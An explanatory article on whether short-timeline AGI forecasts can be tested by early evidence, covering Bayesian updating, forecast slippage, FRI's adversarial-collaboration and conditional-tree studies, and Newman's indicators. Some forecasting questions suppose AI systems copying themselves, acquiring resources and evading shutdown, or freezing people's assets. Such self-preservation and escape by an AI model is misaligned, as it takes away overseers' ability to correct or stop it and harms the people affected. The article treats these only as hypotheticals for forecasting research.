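# Whether short-timeline AI forecasts can be tested by waiting for early evidence

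## What are short timelines, and why would anyone propose to wait?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability. The level people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans do. People with short timelines think that AGI, or something close to it, will probably arrive within a few years, usually by about 2030. Others expect it to take decades.

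The two groups have argued for years about how AI progress works. Since early 2025, people in both have also tried to test short timelines by writing down what should happen in the next year or two if they are right, then waiting to check. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI, made an early proposal of this kind in January 2025. He proposed it because, as he explained in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025), nobody can settle much else in AI policy while the arrival date of AGI is so uncertain.

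### What a timeline forecast consists of

A usable forecast names a milestone and spreads probability over the dates when it might arrive. Forecasters choose different milestones, which causes a good deal of confusion. Newman uses "AGI" for AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, including any jobs that appear in the future. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work autonomously at scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also tracks a narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. According to the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an AI company has reached this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One person could consistently expect the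 Automated Coder in 2029 and Newman's AGI in 2045, so comparing two people's dates is of little use without knowing how each defines the milestone.

The probabilities need as much care. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone, made at the start of 2026:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 17% | 23% |
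| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45% | n/a |

The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2027. The median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived, falls in 2030. The median is later because the milestone cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late, and the small probabilities of the many distant years add up to a lot. Although 2027 is the most likely year, the forecaster thinks the chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 is less than 25%.

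The best-known short-timeline forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Published in April 2025, it tells a dated story in which AI coding agents speed up AI research during 2027 and far exceed human ability soon afterwards. That November, the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title as their expected date. Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication for strong AGI, which the team defines as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, faster and more cheaply, was 2028, while Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen each had 2031. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote much of the story's prose, told readers on launch day, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, to think of it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". He also admitted that the team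 kept 2027 partly because it would have been annoying to change.

When the AI Futures Project later released a new forecasting model, several newspapers compared the old modal year with the new model's median-based output, which made the delay in the group's forecasts look larger than it was. The group's correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, lists the medians year by year. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to about the start of 2035. Both men had previously moved much further in the other direction. Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. By August 2026 the group's timelines had shortened again slightly.

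An uneventful 2027 would be much weaker evidence against a forecast whose mode is 2027 than against one whose median is 2027.

### The people in the dispute

Kokotajlo was a researcher at OpenAI until 2024, when he left, and he then founded the AI Futures Project. His co-author, Lifland, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI systems can automate AI research.

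Anthropic's leaders have given the most aggressive dates. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees at least a 60% chance of a different milestone, an AI model fully training its successor, by the end of 2028.

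Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the leading critics of short-timeline forecasts. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" came out in the same month as *AI 2027*. It compares AI to electricity and argues that the change will be profound but will spread over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly. In their newsletter of the same name, they stress that they do not expect capabilities to stop improving. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing fast. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued instead that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, have basic flaws that more data and computing power will not fix, and he has bet money on this view.

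Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, is between these camps. He thinks transformative AI is more likely than not within ten years, but in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), he gave Anthropic's forecast only about a 6% chance of coming true. Newman is hard to place too, because even in the fastest scenario he could defend, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute takes no side. It surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on past questions, and scores their answers as the outcomes become known.

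### Four terms the tests rely on

An indicator is an event or measurement that can be observed before the forecast date and is more likely under one view than the other. A tripling of AI researchers' output would be an indicator, because people with short timelines expect it much sooner than others do. Better chatbots next year would not be, because everyone in this dispute expects them.

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, built the best-known series, mainly from software tasks. The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. When Greenblatt extended METR's trend in late 2025, he projected a horizon of 16 hours at 50% success for the end of 2026, but only 3 hours at 80%. The measure has several limits, including that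 its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up human work. An uplift of 2x means that AI helps as much as having the same people work twice as fast. Researchers can estimate uplift by running an experiment in which only some workers get an AI tool, or by asking workers, which is cheaper but less reliable. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic employees estimated that AI sped up their own work by 20 to 40%, an uplift of 1.2x to 1.4x.

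Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true. Without them, both sides can claim to have been right. But Narayanan told the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that questions with clear yes-or-no answers tend to be very narrow, while the claims people care about, such as his own view that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, are too broad to fit on a forecasting site. He would rather compare whole worldviews, each with its own set of indicators, and let human judges decide which fits the data better. This would address the broad claims, but the losing side could dispute the verdict. In their newsletter, he and Kapoor also doubt that people would necessarily know whether "AGI" had arrived, even after the fact.

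### Why waiting appeals

Waiting appeals mainly because argument has not settled the dispute. The AI Futures Project thinks that AI which does AI research will improve itself faster and faster. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the important bottlenecks are outside the software, in real-world data and slow adoption, so better technical design cannot remove them. Each side has read the other closely without changing its mind. When Alexander published a long reply to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor found that the questions he thought should decide the dispute were quite different from the ones they would have picked.

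People with shared expertise also disagree about timelines. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, recorded a discussion between two of its researchers whose timelines for key milestones differed by factors of two or three. Part of the trouble is that nobody can say exactly what current systems lack. Newman had named memory and continuous learning as candidates, but in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* he conceded that he knew something was missing but did not really know what.

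People's opinions also swing a lot when they haven't written down predictions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and, as Wiblin (2026) recounts, was calling them "alien tools" two months later. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a wave of new interest in their essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They found this strange because their thesis never depended on weak models, and they asked how good the evidence behind people's view of the whole trajectory was if one product launch could shift it. Fixing a prediction in advance at least stops people from deciding after the event what it meant.

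Somebody who expects AGI in early 2027 has to expect extraordinary things in 2026, unless they are counting on a sudden breakthrough, while somebody who expects it in 2060 can accept almost anything that happens in 2026. When the *AI 2027* team asks Narayanan and Kapoor what 2027 will look like, the two reply that it will look much like 2025. They also say that a new breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. So in the near term the short view runs most of the risk of being proved wrong, and the long view gains support mainly when things fail to happen.

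The risk that early evidence will contradict a forecast depends on how short its timeline is. In July 2025 members of both camps met for two days at a workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed and were surprised to find none. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen described the attempt that November in a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. By then the three short-timeline authors had medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, which are consistent with a fairly ordinary 2026. Such a year would be much harder to reconcile with Anthropic's date. The five writers still wanted metrics that could distinguish their two predicted futures ahead of time, and said they were working on some together.

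### Three ways to wait

The simplest way to test a forecast is to wait for its date. Greenblatt would call Anthropic's forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of the following: run AI research and development with virtually no human help, do the same for the remote part of scientific research in most relevant fields, or automate the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely. As of December 2026, that date has not arrived. Even when it does, one miss will be only limited evidence against a forecaster, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 50% chance should fail to happen half the time.

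The larger drawback of waiting is that, if the forecast is right, confirmation comes too late, at the same time as the thing people needed to prepare for. Greenblatt (2025) said he was offering a dated path to powerful AI so that people could change their minds "before it is too late". The philosopher Toby Ord, who favours wide distributions over confident dates, warned in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that people commonly make the mistake of treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

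This is why people look for earlier indicators. The ideal one, according to Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, is an event that Anthropic expects and he does not, and that would move him a long way towards Anthropic's view if it happened. Newman drew up a public list of about ten indicators, including wide adoption of AI agents and at least one fundamentally new technique a year. He wrote that on a fast path there should be major progress on many of them in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026. He acknowledged a gap in the list, since people outside the leading companies may not be able to see how much AI is accelerating AI research, which is probably the most important sign.

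A third approach measures how fast the world is moving along a written scenario with dates. *AI 2027* suits this approach because it describes each period in turn, with numbers where possible. Suppose a scenario allots twelve months to some progress that actually takes eighteen. The pace multiplier, real speed divided by predicted speed, is then 12/18, or about 0.67. A yes-or-no indicator would record only a miss, but the multiplier also shows how large the miss was, and anyone can calculate it long before the scenario's final date.

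In 2021 Kokotajlo published an earlier year-by-year sketch, "What 2026 Looks Like". Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not sympathetic judges, call its technical predictions eerily accurate and its predictions about social effects mostly wrong in direction. Anyone grading a scenario therefore has to decide which parts count. Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that his team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines and government involvement, and then filled in many details that it knew were individually unlikely. Whichever details are graded, a world that kept perfect pace with *AI 2027* through 2026 would still not have reached the part that the two camps disagree about most, because the story speeds up steeply later, once AI takes over AI research.

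## How much could one or two years of evidence tell us?

How far an observation should move someone from one view towards another depends on how probable each view made it. If both sides thought a quiet 2026 was likely, a quiet 2026 would do little to settle their dispute. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising beliefs, lets us calculate the size of the shift.

### Bayes' rule and a missed date

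The rule is simplest in terms of odds. Two views that seem equally likely have odds of 1 to 1, and a view that seems four times as likely as its rival has odds of 4 to 1. After an observation, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other:

new odds = old odds × (probability on view A ÷ probability on view B)

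A ratio of 1 leaves belief where it was. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the more belief should move.

Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027 but attached no probability to the forecast. Some of its statements use the words "we expect" and others only "could", so Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, assumed that the company meant about 50% (the fast view). His own figure was 6% (the slow view). The chance of powerful AI failing to arrive by mid-2027 is therefore 50% on the fast view and 94% on the slow view. If it doesn't arrive by then, the likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.94, or about 0.53. Someone who started at even odds would then have odds of 0.53 to 1 on the fast view, which is a probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35%.

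A fall from 50% to 35% is modest. Someone who started out 80% confident in the fast view would still be 68% confident. Arrival would change people's confidence much more. Its likelihood ratio is 50/6, or 8.3, which would raise an undecided person from 50% to 89%.

A person with even odds on the two views should think that powerful AI has a 28% chance of arriving by mid-2027, halfway between 6% and 50%. Their confidence in the short-timeline view therefore has a 72% chance of falling to 35% and a 28% chance of rising to 89%, which averages to the 50% they started with. The expected change is zero for any consistent set of beliefs, so anyone who expects, on average, to become less confident in a view should already be less confident in it.

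The result also depends on how likely Anthropic thought the milestone was when it wrote "we expect". If it meant a 25% chance, the missed date would move an undecided person only from 50% to 44%. If it meant 90%, the same miss would move them below 10%. When a forecaster gives no probability, a miss is hard to interpret, even if other people define the milestone precisely.

### Why an earlier indicator can count for more

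We can now add an indicator due a year before the date, namely whether AI will triple the output of research engineers at the leading companies by mid-2026. The assumed chance of this is 80% on the fast view and 10% on the slow view. The table gives invented probabilities for each combination of indicator and date. The last column is for someone who started at 50%.

| What happens | Chance on the fast view | Chance on the slow view | Belief in the fast view afterwards |
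|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator appears, powerful AI arrives on time | 48% | 4% | 92% |
| Indicator appears, powerful AI does not arrive | 32% | 6% | 84% |
| Indicator fails, powerful AI arrives anyway | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| Neither happens | 18% | 88% | 17% |

If mid-2026 passes without the indicator, the likelihood ratio is 20/90, or 0.22, and belief in the fast view drops to 18%. Missing the mid-2027 date alone lowers it only to 35%, and does so a year later. The missing indicator is stronger evidence because people with the fast view are more confident in the indicator than in the date. They gave the date only an even chance, so missing it counts little against their view. But the indicator would come first on almost every route to powerful AI by mid-2027, and on many routes that arrive a year or two late.

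This works only if progress is fairly smooth, as Greenblatt explicitly assumed when he worked backwards from Anthropic's date to what should happen before it. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough should barely change their mind when early signs don't appear. The third row of the table shows such a breakthrough. It comes without warning and was equally unlikely under both views, so it favours neither.

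People can also easily count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the ratio for the failed indicator (0.22) by the ratio for the missed date (0.53) would lower belief in the fast view to 11%, but the correct figure is the 17% in the last row. Once the indicator has failed, people with the fast view no longer expect powerful AI by the date. They now give a 90% chance that the date will pass without it, compared with 98% on the slow view, so the missed date adds almost no evidence. Similarly, ten failed predictions that all depend on one trend may provide little more evidence than one.

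The second row shows the reverse case, in which the indicator appears but the date is then missed. The fast view is still well ahead, at 84%, because a one-year delay counts only slightly against it when events have otherwise gone as its holders predicted.

### When a forecast date slips

A forecaster can move their predicted date for AGI every year without being evasive. Critics of short timelines often complain that AGI is always a few years away, and sometimes the complaint is fair.

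Suppose someone thinks AGI has a constant hazard of 20% a year, meaning that if it has not arrived by the start of a year, it has a 20% chance of arriving during that year. The chance that AGI has not arrived after t years is 0.8 to the power t, which falls to one half when t is about 3.1, so the median arrival date is about 3.1 years away. If a year passes without AGI or any other news, the hazard is still 20% and the median is again about 3.1 years away. Forecasts made at the start of 2026, 2027 and 2028 would therefore have medians in early 2029, 2030 and 2031, even though the forecaster used the same model each time.

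As time passes without AGI, this forecaster has to lower the probability that it arrives by a fixed date. At the start of 2026, the forecaster should give AGI a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. That should fall to 59% after one year without AGI and to 49% after two. A critic who wants to hold the forecaster to account would do better to record these probabilities than the median.

The median would move at a different speed if the hazard followed a different pattern. The hypothetical forecast in the earlier table gave 2026 only a 6% chance, so an uneventful 2026 would delay its 2030 median by just four or five months. A second uneventful year would move the median past 2030.

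A median can also slip by more than a year per year, because most forecasters are unsure of the yearly chance of AGI. Suppose a forecaster thinks that chance is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. One year without AGI lowers their belief in the 20% figure to 45%, and five years lower it to 27%. The first year pushes their median back by about two and a half years. When Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030 in about nine months, the passing of time could explain only a small part of the change. The rest came from revising his view, as a forecaster should when progress is slower than expected.

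A slipping forecast becomes suspicious when the forecaster learns nothing from the delay. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year should expect five years in a row without it about a third of the time, so a run of that length doesn't discredit the forecast. Ten in a row should happen only 11% of the time. A person who still says 20% after that, and offers no new reason, is claiming to know the yearly probability far better than their record suggests. A forecast of 50% a year becomes doubtful sooner, because five years without AGI would have only a 3% chance. It is also a bad sign if the forecaster named early indicators that failed, then moved them back along with the date without losing any confidence, or quietly changed the definition of the milestone.

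### Easy tests, hard tests and shared predictions

Many proposed tests are so easy to pass that passing is only weak evidence for the fast view, though failing is strong evidence against it. Suppose an improvement in AI next year has a 97% chance of happening on the fast view and an 80% chance on the slow view. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 97/80, or about 1.2, and someone who gave the fast view a 50% chance would move to 55%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 3/20, or 0.15, and the same person would drop to 13%.

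A computer that could not learn to play decent chess would plainly lack general intelligence, but AGI was not about to follow when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Whenever AI passes a test of this kind, people with short timelines tend to feel vindicated, and people with long timelines reply that they expected it too. If they did expect it, and said so beforehand, they are right that the result should not change their forecasts much.

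Hard tests are lopsided in the other direction. If an event has a 10% chance on the fast view and a 0.5% chance on the slow view, seeing it would raise an undecided person's confidence in the fast view from 50% to 95%, while not seeing it would lower that confidence only to about 47%. An announcement next month that AI had fully automated a research laboratory would be such an event. Its absence would be only weak evidence against the fast view, so sceptics cannot make a strong case by listing dramatic events that have not happened yet.

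If two views give the same probability to everything that could happen in the next two years, every likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of evidence from those years can favor one view over the other. Both camps ran into something close to this at the workshop where they looked for near-term disagreements and found none. Even views with quite different medians can be nearly impossible to tell apart at first. Suppose one view gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving within two years and the other gives it 1%. Two years without AGI would then lower an undecided person's probability for the first view from 50% to about 49%.

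### How far would near-term evidence move real people?

The examples so far use invented probabilities, but the Forecasting Research Institute has collected real ones from people on two sides of a dispute. The participants disagreed over whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the Institute defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Because the dispute was about risk rather than dates, the study's numbers don't show how far events in 2026 should move a forecast for AGI. But the study used the same kind of reasoning, and it is a rare case of people writing down in advance how much they would change their minds.

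The study grew out of a forecasting tournament that the Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters there often agreed about what AI would do in the short term but disagreed widely about extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the Institute's attempt to find the source of that disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Institute brought together 22 people for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most were safety researchers or generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had suggested many of them.

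Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on a private forum, and met a member of the other group for a video call every two weeks, where each had to summarise the other's position before proposing questions. The Institute was looking for cruxes, or questions whose answers would substantially change a person's forecast, and wanted them to resolve by 2030. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts, and a few of these into versions that took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability they would give to catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used those answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe each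 person should give if it did not happen.

They then scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce their uncertainty about the final question. If p is the person's probability of catastrophe and c is their probability that the event will happen, the score is

H(p) − [c × H(p if it happens) + (1 − c) × H(p if it does not)]

Here H is entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty: H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x). It is highest when x is 50% and zero when the person is certain. Dividing the score by H(p) gives it as a share of the maximum, which is what the person would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

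Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary participant, Alice, who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it can, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it can't, it will fall to 15.7%. The question is worth only about 2% of what the oracle would be worth, even though the change in her estimate seems substantial. By the study's standards, it was a good question. The median value of each person's most informative question was about 5% of the maximum in the concerned group and 10% among the sceptics.

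A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer together, so the researchers also measured how far each answer would narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways of replicating on their own, acquire resources, and evade attempts to switch them off. This was the best available question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs.

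For the median pair it would do little. The report calls them Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. Their other answers were:

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities by 2030 | 15% | 31.5% | n/a |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | about 30 points |
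| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | about 19 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's two estimates of how likely the finding was and arrived at about 22%. After weighting the two outcomes, they calculated that the question should be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%. (They measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A plain average of the two gaps gives about 21.7 points, which is a slightly smaller improvement.)

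Most of this narrowing would come from Yael becoming less worried as the years pass without evaluators finding the abilities. If they do find them, Yael becomes more worried, Blake's view hardly changes, and the two end up further apart than before. The groups as a whole show a similar pattern. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

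A sceptic who starts with a low estimate cannot expect to raise it much. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think there is more than a 10% chance of later raising that figure above 1%, because their possible future estimates must average out to their present one. The same constraint applies to dates. Greenblatt gave powerful AI a 6% chance of arriving by early 2027, so he could not consistently have thought there was more than a 12% chance that evidence would ever bring him to 50%. A sceptic who says "I don't expect anything next year to change my mind much" may just be stating a consequence of their forecast. Asking what would change their mind, however unlikely they think it is, reveals more.

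There is another reason to expect small numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute suggested in its summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would close much of the gap, since they would already disagree less if such a question existed. This is only a tendency. The full report gives a hypothetical example of two people who put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40% and would agree almost completely once they knew whether AI had transformed economic growth by 2030. Waiting would resolve their disagreement because it is about a near-term event. Blake and Yael also disagree about the seventy years after 2030. A dispute over whether powerful AI will arrive by early 2027 is much more like the hypothetical case, so waiting should do more to resolve it than to resolve a dispute about 2100.

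The questions that matter for estimating risk also differ from those that matter for estimating timelines. The median person in each group would not have changed their estimate of risk on learning that the American economy had grown by an average of 4% a year or more from 2023 to 2030. Most questions about AI capabilities were not strong cruxes either. On the Institute's longer-range questions, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Evidence about capabilities and growth had little effect on their estimates of risk partly because both groups already expected very capable AI. The same evidence could be among the most useful available to someone trying to find out whether such AI will come in 2028 or 2060.

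Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, each group found it most informative to ask whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five well-known researchers who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If those researchers became much less worried, most sceptics would not change their own estimates at all.

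Forecasts changed only slightly over eight weeks of argument. The median concerned forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the median sceptical forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to news rather than to the other group's arguments. Policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4 was released, shortly before the study began. Small shifts are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, found that about 34% of respondents reported that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

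These numbers are rough, since each side had only eleven people, chosen for their disagreement, and the researchers warn that they could not reliably rank many of the questions against each other. They also didn't ask how people's views would change if several surprising events happened together. Five questions that would each close 5% of the gap might together close a quarter of it, or barely more than 5% if they overlap heavily. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the study, and Peter Scoblic had earlier proposed using clusters of forecasting questions to show early on which of several imagined futures was emerging, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition*.

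### Searching for better questions

If the best near-term question closes only 5% of a gap, the forecasters may have been asking the wrong questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a companion project in which the Institute looked into this possibility. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a distant outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI before 2100, and branches through earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

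The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the final risk, then to name events that would shift that estimate a good deal, usually at several dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though that chance could be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. This stopped people from choosing dramatic events they never expected to see. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions with full resolution criteria, and eight superforecasters estimated how much each would affect their view.

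The researchers then compared 13 of these with the ten most popular suitable questions about AI on two public forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The difference was just as large for later dates, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

A question can be nine times as informative as another and still tell us little. The best of the popular questions scored only 0.28% of the maximum, and the best interview question due by 2030 scored 3.55%. That interview question asked whether AI systems would do serious administrative harm to a country's people, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year. A question about deep learning revenue, which is closer to the measures people use for timelines,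 scored 1.68%. All these figures come from eight fairly sceptical forecasters working quickly on unusually difficult questions. But they suggest that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how much its answer should change anyone's mind, and that people designing tests of short timelines should work out the likelihood ratios before they start watching for evidence.

The same calculation can show why two people disagree. They may disagree about how likely an event is, or only about what it would mean. Waiting settles only the disagreement about whether the event will happen. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a later post that builds on the Institute's work, recommends answering another person's set of questions with one's own probabilities and seeing what forecast results.

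In August 2024 the Institute opened some of its questions to the public in a series on the forecasting site Metaculus. Visitors can forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative earlier indicators, then say how each indicator's outcome would change their estimate of extinction (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). *Risk Analysis* published a journal version of the adversarial collaboration, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. The Institute also now runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts who answer questions about nearer-term developments.

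Most of the questions from the 2023 study do not resolve until 2030. McCaslin and colleagues want to check then whether forecasters change their minds by as much as they said they would. The Institute has left open how much a group's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in its forecasts for 2100.

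## What early evidence does each side expect to see?

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025), Newman described the slowest and the fastest futures he could defend, then looked for indicators an outsider could use to tell them apart. He attached no probabilities to the indicators.

### Newman's slow and fast scenarios

In the slow scenario, developers gain less and less from making models larger and training them on more text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, keep breaking records, but only on self-contained problems with answers that are easy to check. They have particular trouble with tasks that take a person more than a few hours. Companies promote 2025 as the year of the "agent", meaning software that pursues a goal with little supervision, but most agents disappoint, and pundits continue to announce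 the year of the agent after 2030. Better agents require breakthroughs as large as the invention of reasoning models, and such breakthroughs come only every few years. By 2035 AI is at least as much a part of daily life as the smartphone and has disrupted some large companies, but the world works much as it did before.

AI speeds up AI research in this scenario too, though only about twofold. Newman explained the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI takes over a share s of someone's work and does it k times as fast, the person's output rises by a factor of

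1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/k]

If AI does half of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the overall speedup is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. If AI did that half a thousand times as fast, the speedup would still be just under 2, because the researcher has to do the other half at the old speed.

In the fast scenario, AI-generated training data makes up for the shortage of human text, and AI tools do most of the work of designing and running experiments. For a while, AI is superhuman at mathematics and code but poor at setting a research agenda. Researchers get through this period quickly because they can try so many ideas. A few breakthroughs let models learn continuously and keep notes that they can revise. AI agents get mixed results in 2025 and spread through homes and workplaces in 2026.

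Newman doubted that even this path could reach AGI before the end of 2028, because breakthroughs are rare. He counted only one major breakthrough in the about 22 months between GPT-4 and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. He thought AGI would need several more, so he allowed at least twice as long, or 44 months, which from January 2025 runs to September 2028. He thought reaching AGI sooner would require nearly all of the following: several unexpected breakthroughs within two years, small improvements in training that suddenly produced large gains in skills such as long-range planning, and extremely fast progress in getting more out of each chip.

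### How the indicators stand in December 2026

Newman's deadline for progress on nearly all of his indicators is the end of 2026, four weeks away. Much of the public evidence appears in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), a review that the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July. Another piece of evidence comes from *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, in which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues gave an AI agent a real job to do on the open internet. The table counts an indicator as met if there has been major progress on it, which is all Newman asked for.

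| Indicator | Verdict | Main evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning improves beyond mathematics and code | Met | On set tasks from 44 professions, graders prefer the human's answer to the best model's less than 5% of the time | Wiblin |
| Models succeed at tasks without clear right answers | Undecidable | Scores are low but rising, and no test compares the rate with that for tidy tasks | Wiblin |
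| AI does work that does not fit in a chat window | Met | Agents turn one short prompt into a whole app or computer game | Wiblin |
| Systems resist silly mistakes and deliberate trickery | Undecidable | Odd mistakes continue, and Newman named no measure of resistance to trickery | Wiblin |
| People widely use agents in open environments | Met, mainly in software | An agent built an iPhone app and published it in Apple's store, with one manual intervention | Kapoor and colleagues |
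| People hand over longer and longer tasks | Met | Programmers leave agents to work for 10 or 20 hours | Wiblin |
| Adoption spreads beyond enthusiasts | Undecidable | Millions of people have agents, but the reason for the spread is unclear | Wiblin |
| A larger model is better at many things at once | Met, but late | Anthropic's Mythos made about six months of progress in three | Wiblin |
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | Met | The industry is investing about $600 billion in 2026, and the world's AI computing capacity triples each year | Wiblin |
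| One fundamentally new technique appears each year | Unmet | Larger models and more reinforcement learning seem to explain the gains | Wiblin |

The date of the check can change the result. Greenblatt had thought there was a reasonable case for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that summer. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate and substantially lowered his probability of AGI before 2029. In October 2025, most people still found agents too unreliable to use. In December, tens of thousands of programmers tried Claude Opus 4.5 and found that it could work on sizeable projects unsupervised. Anyone who applied Newman's test for 2025 in October would probably have favoured the slow scenario, but by New Year the same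 test would have favoured the fast one, at least in software.

Most of the doubt is about messy work. The comparison across 44 professions comes from GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI built with experienced professionals. When OpenAI released it in September 2025, the best models beat the humans about 40% of the time. Later scores look impressive, but they came from AI graders, whereas people graded the original answers. The tasks are also well specified, but a large part of most jobs is deciding what needs doing.

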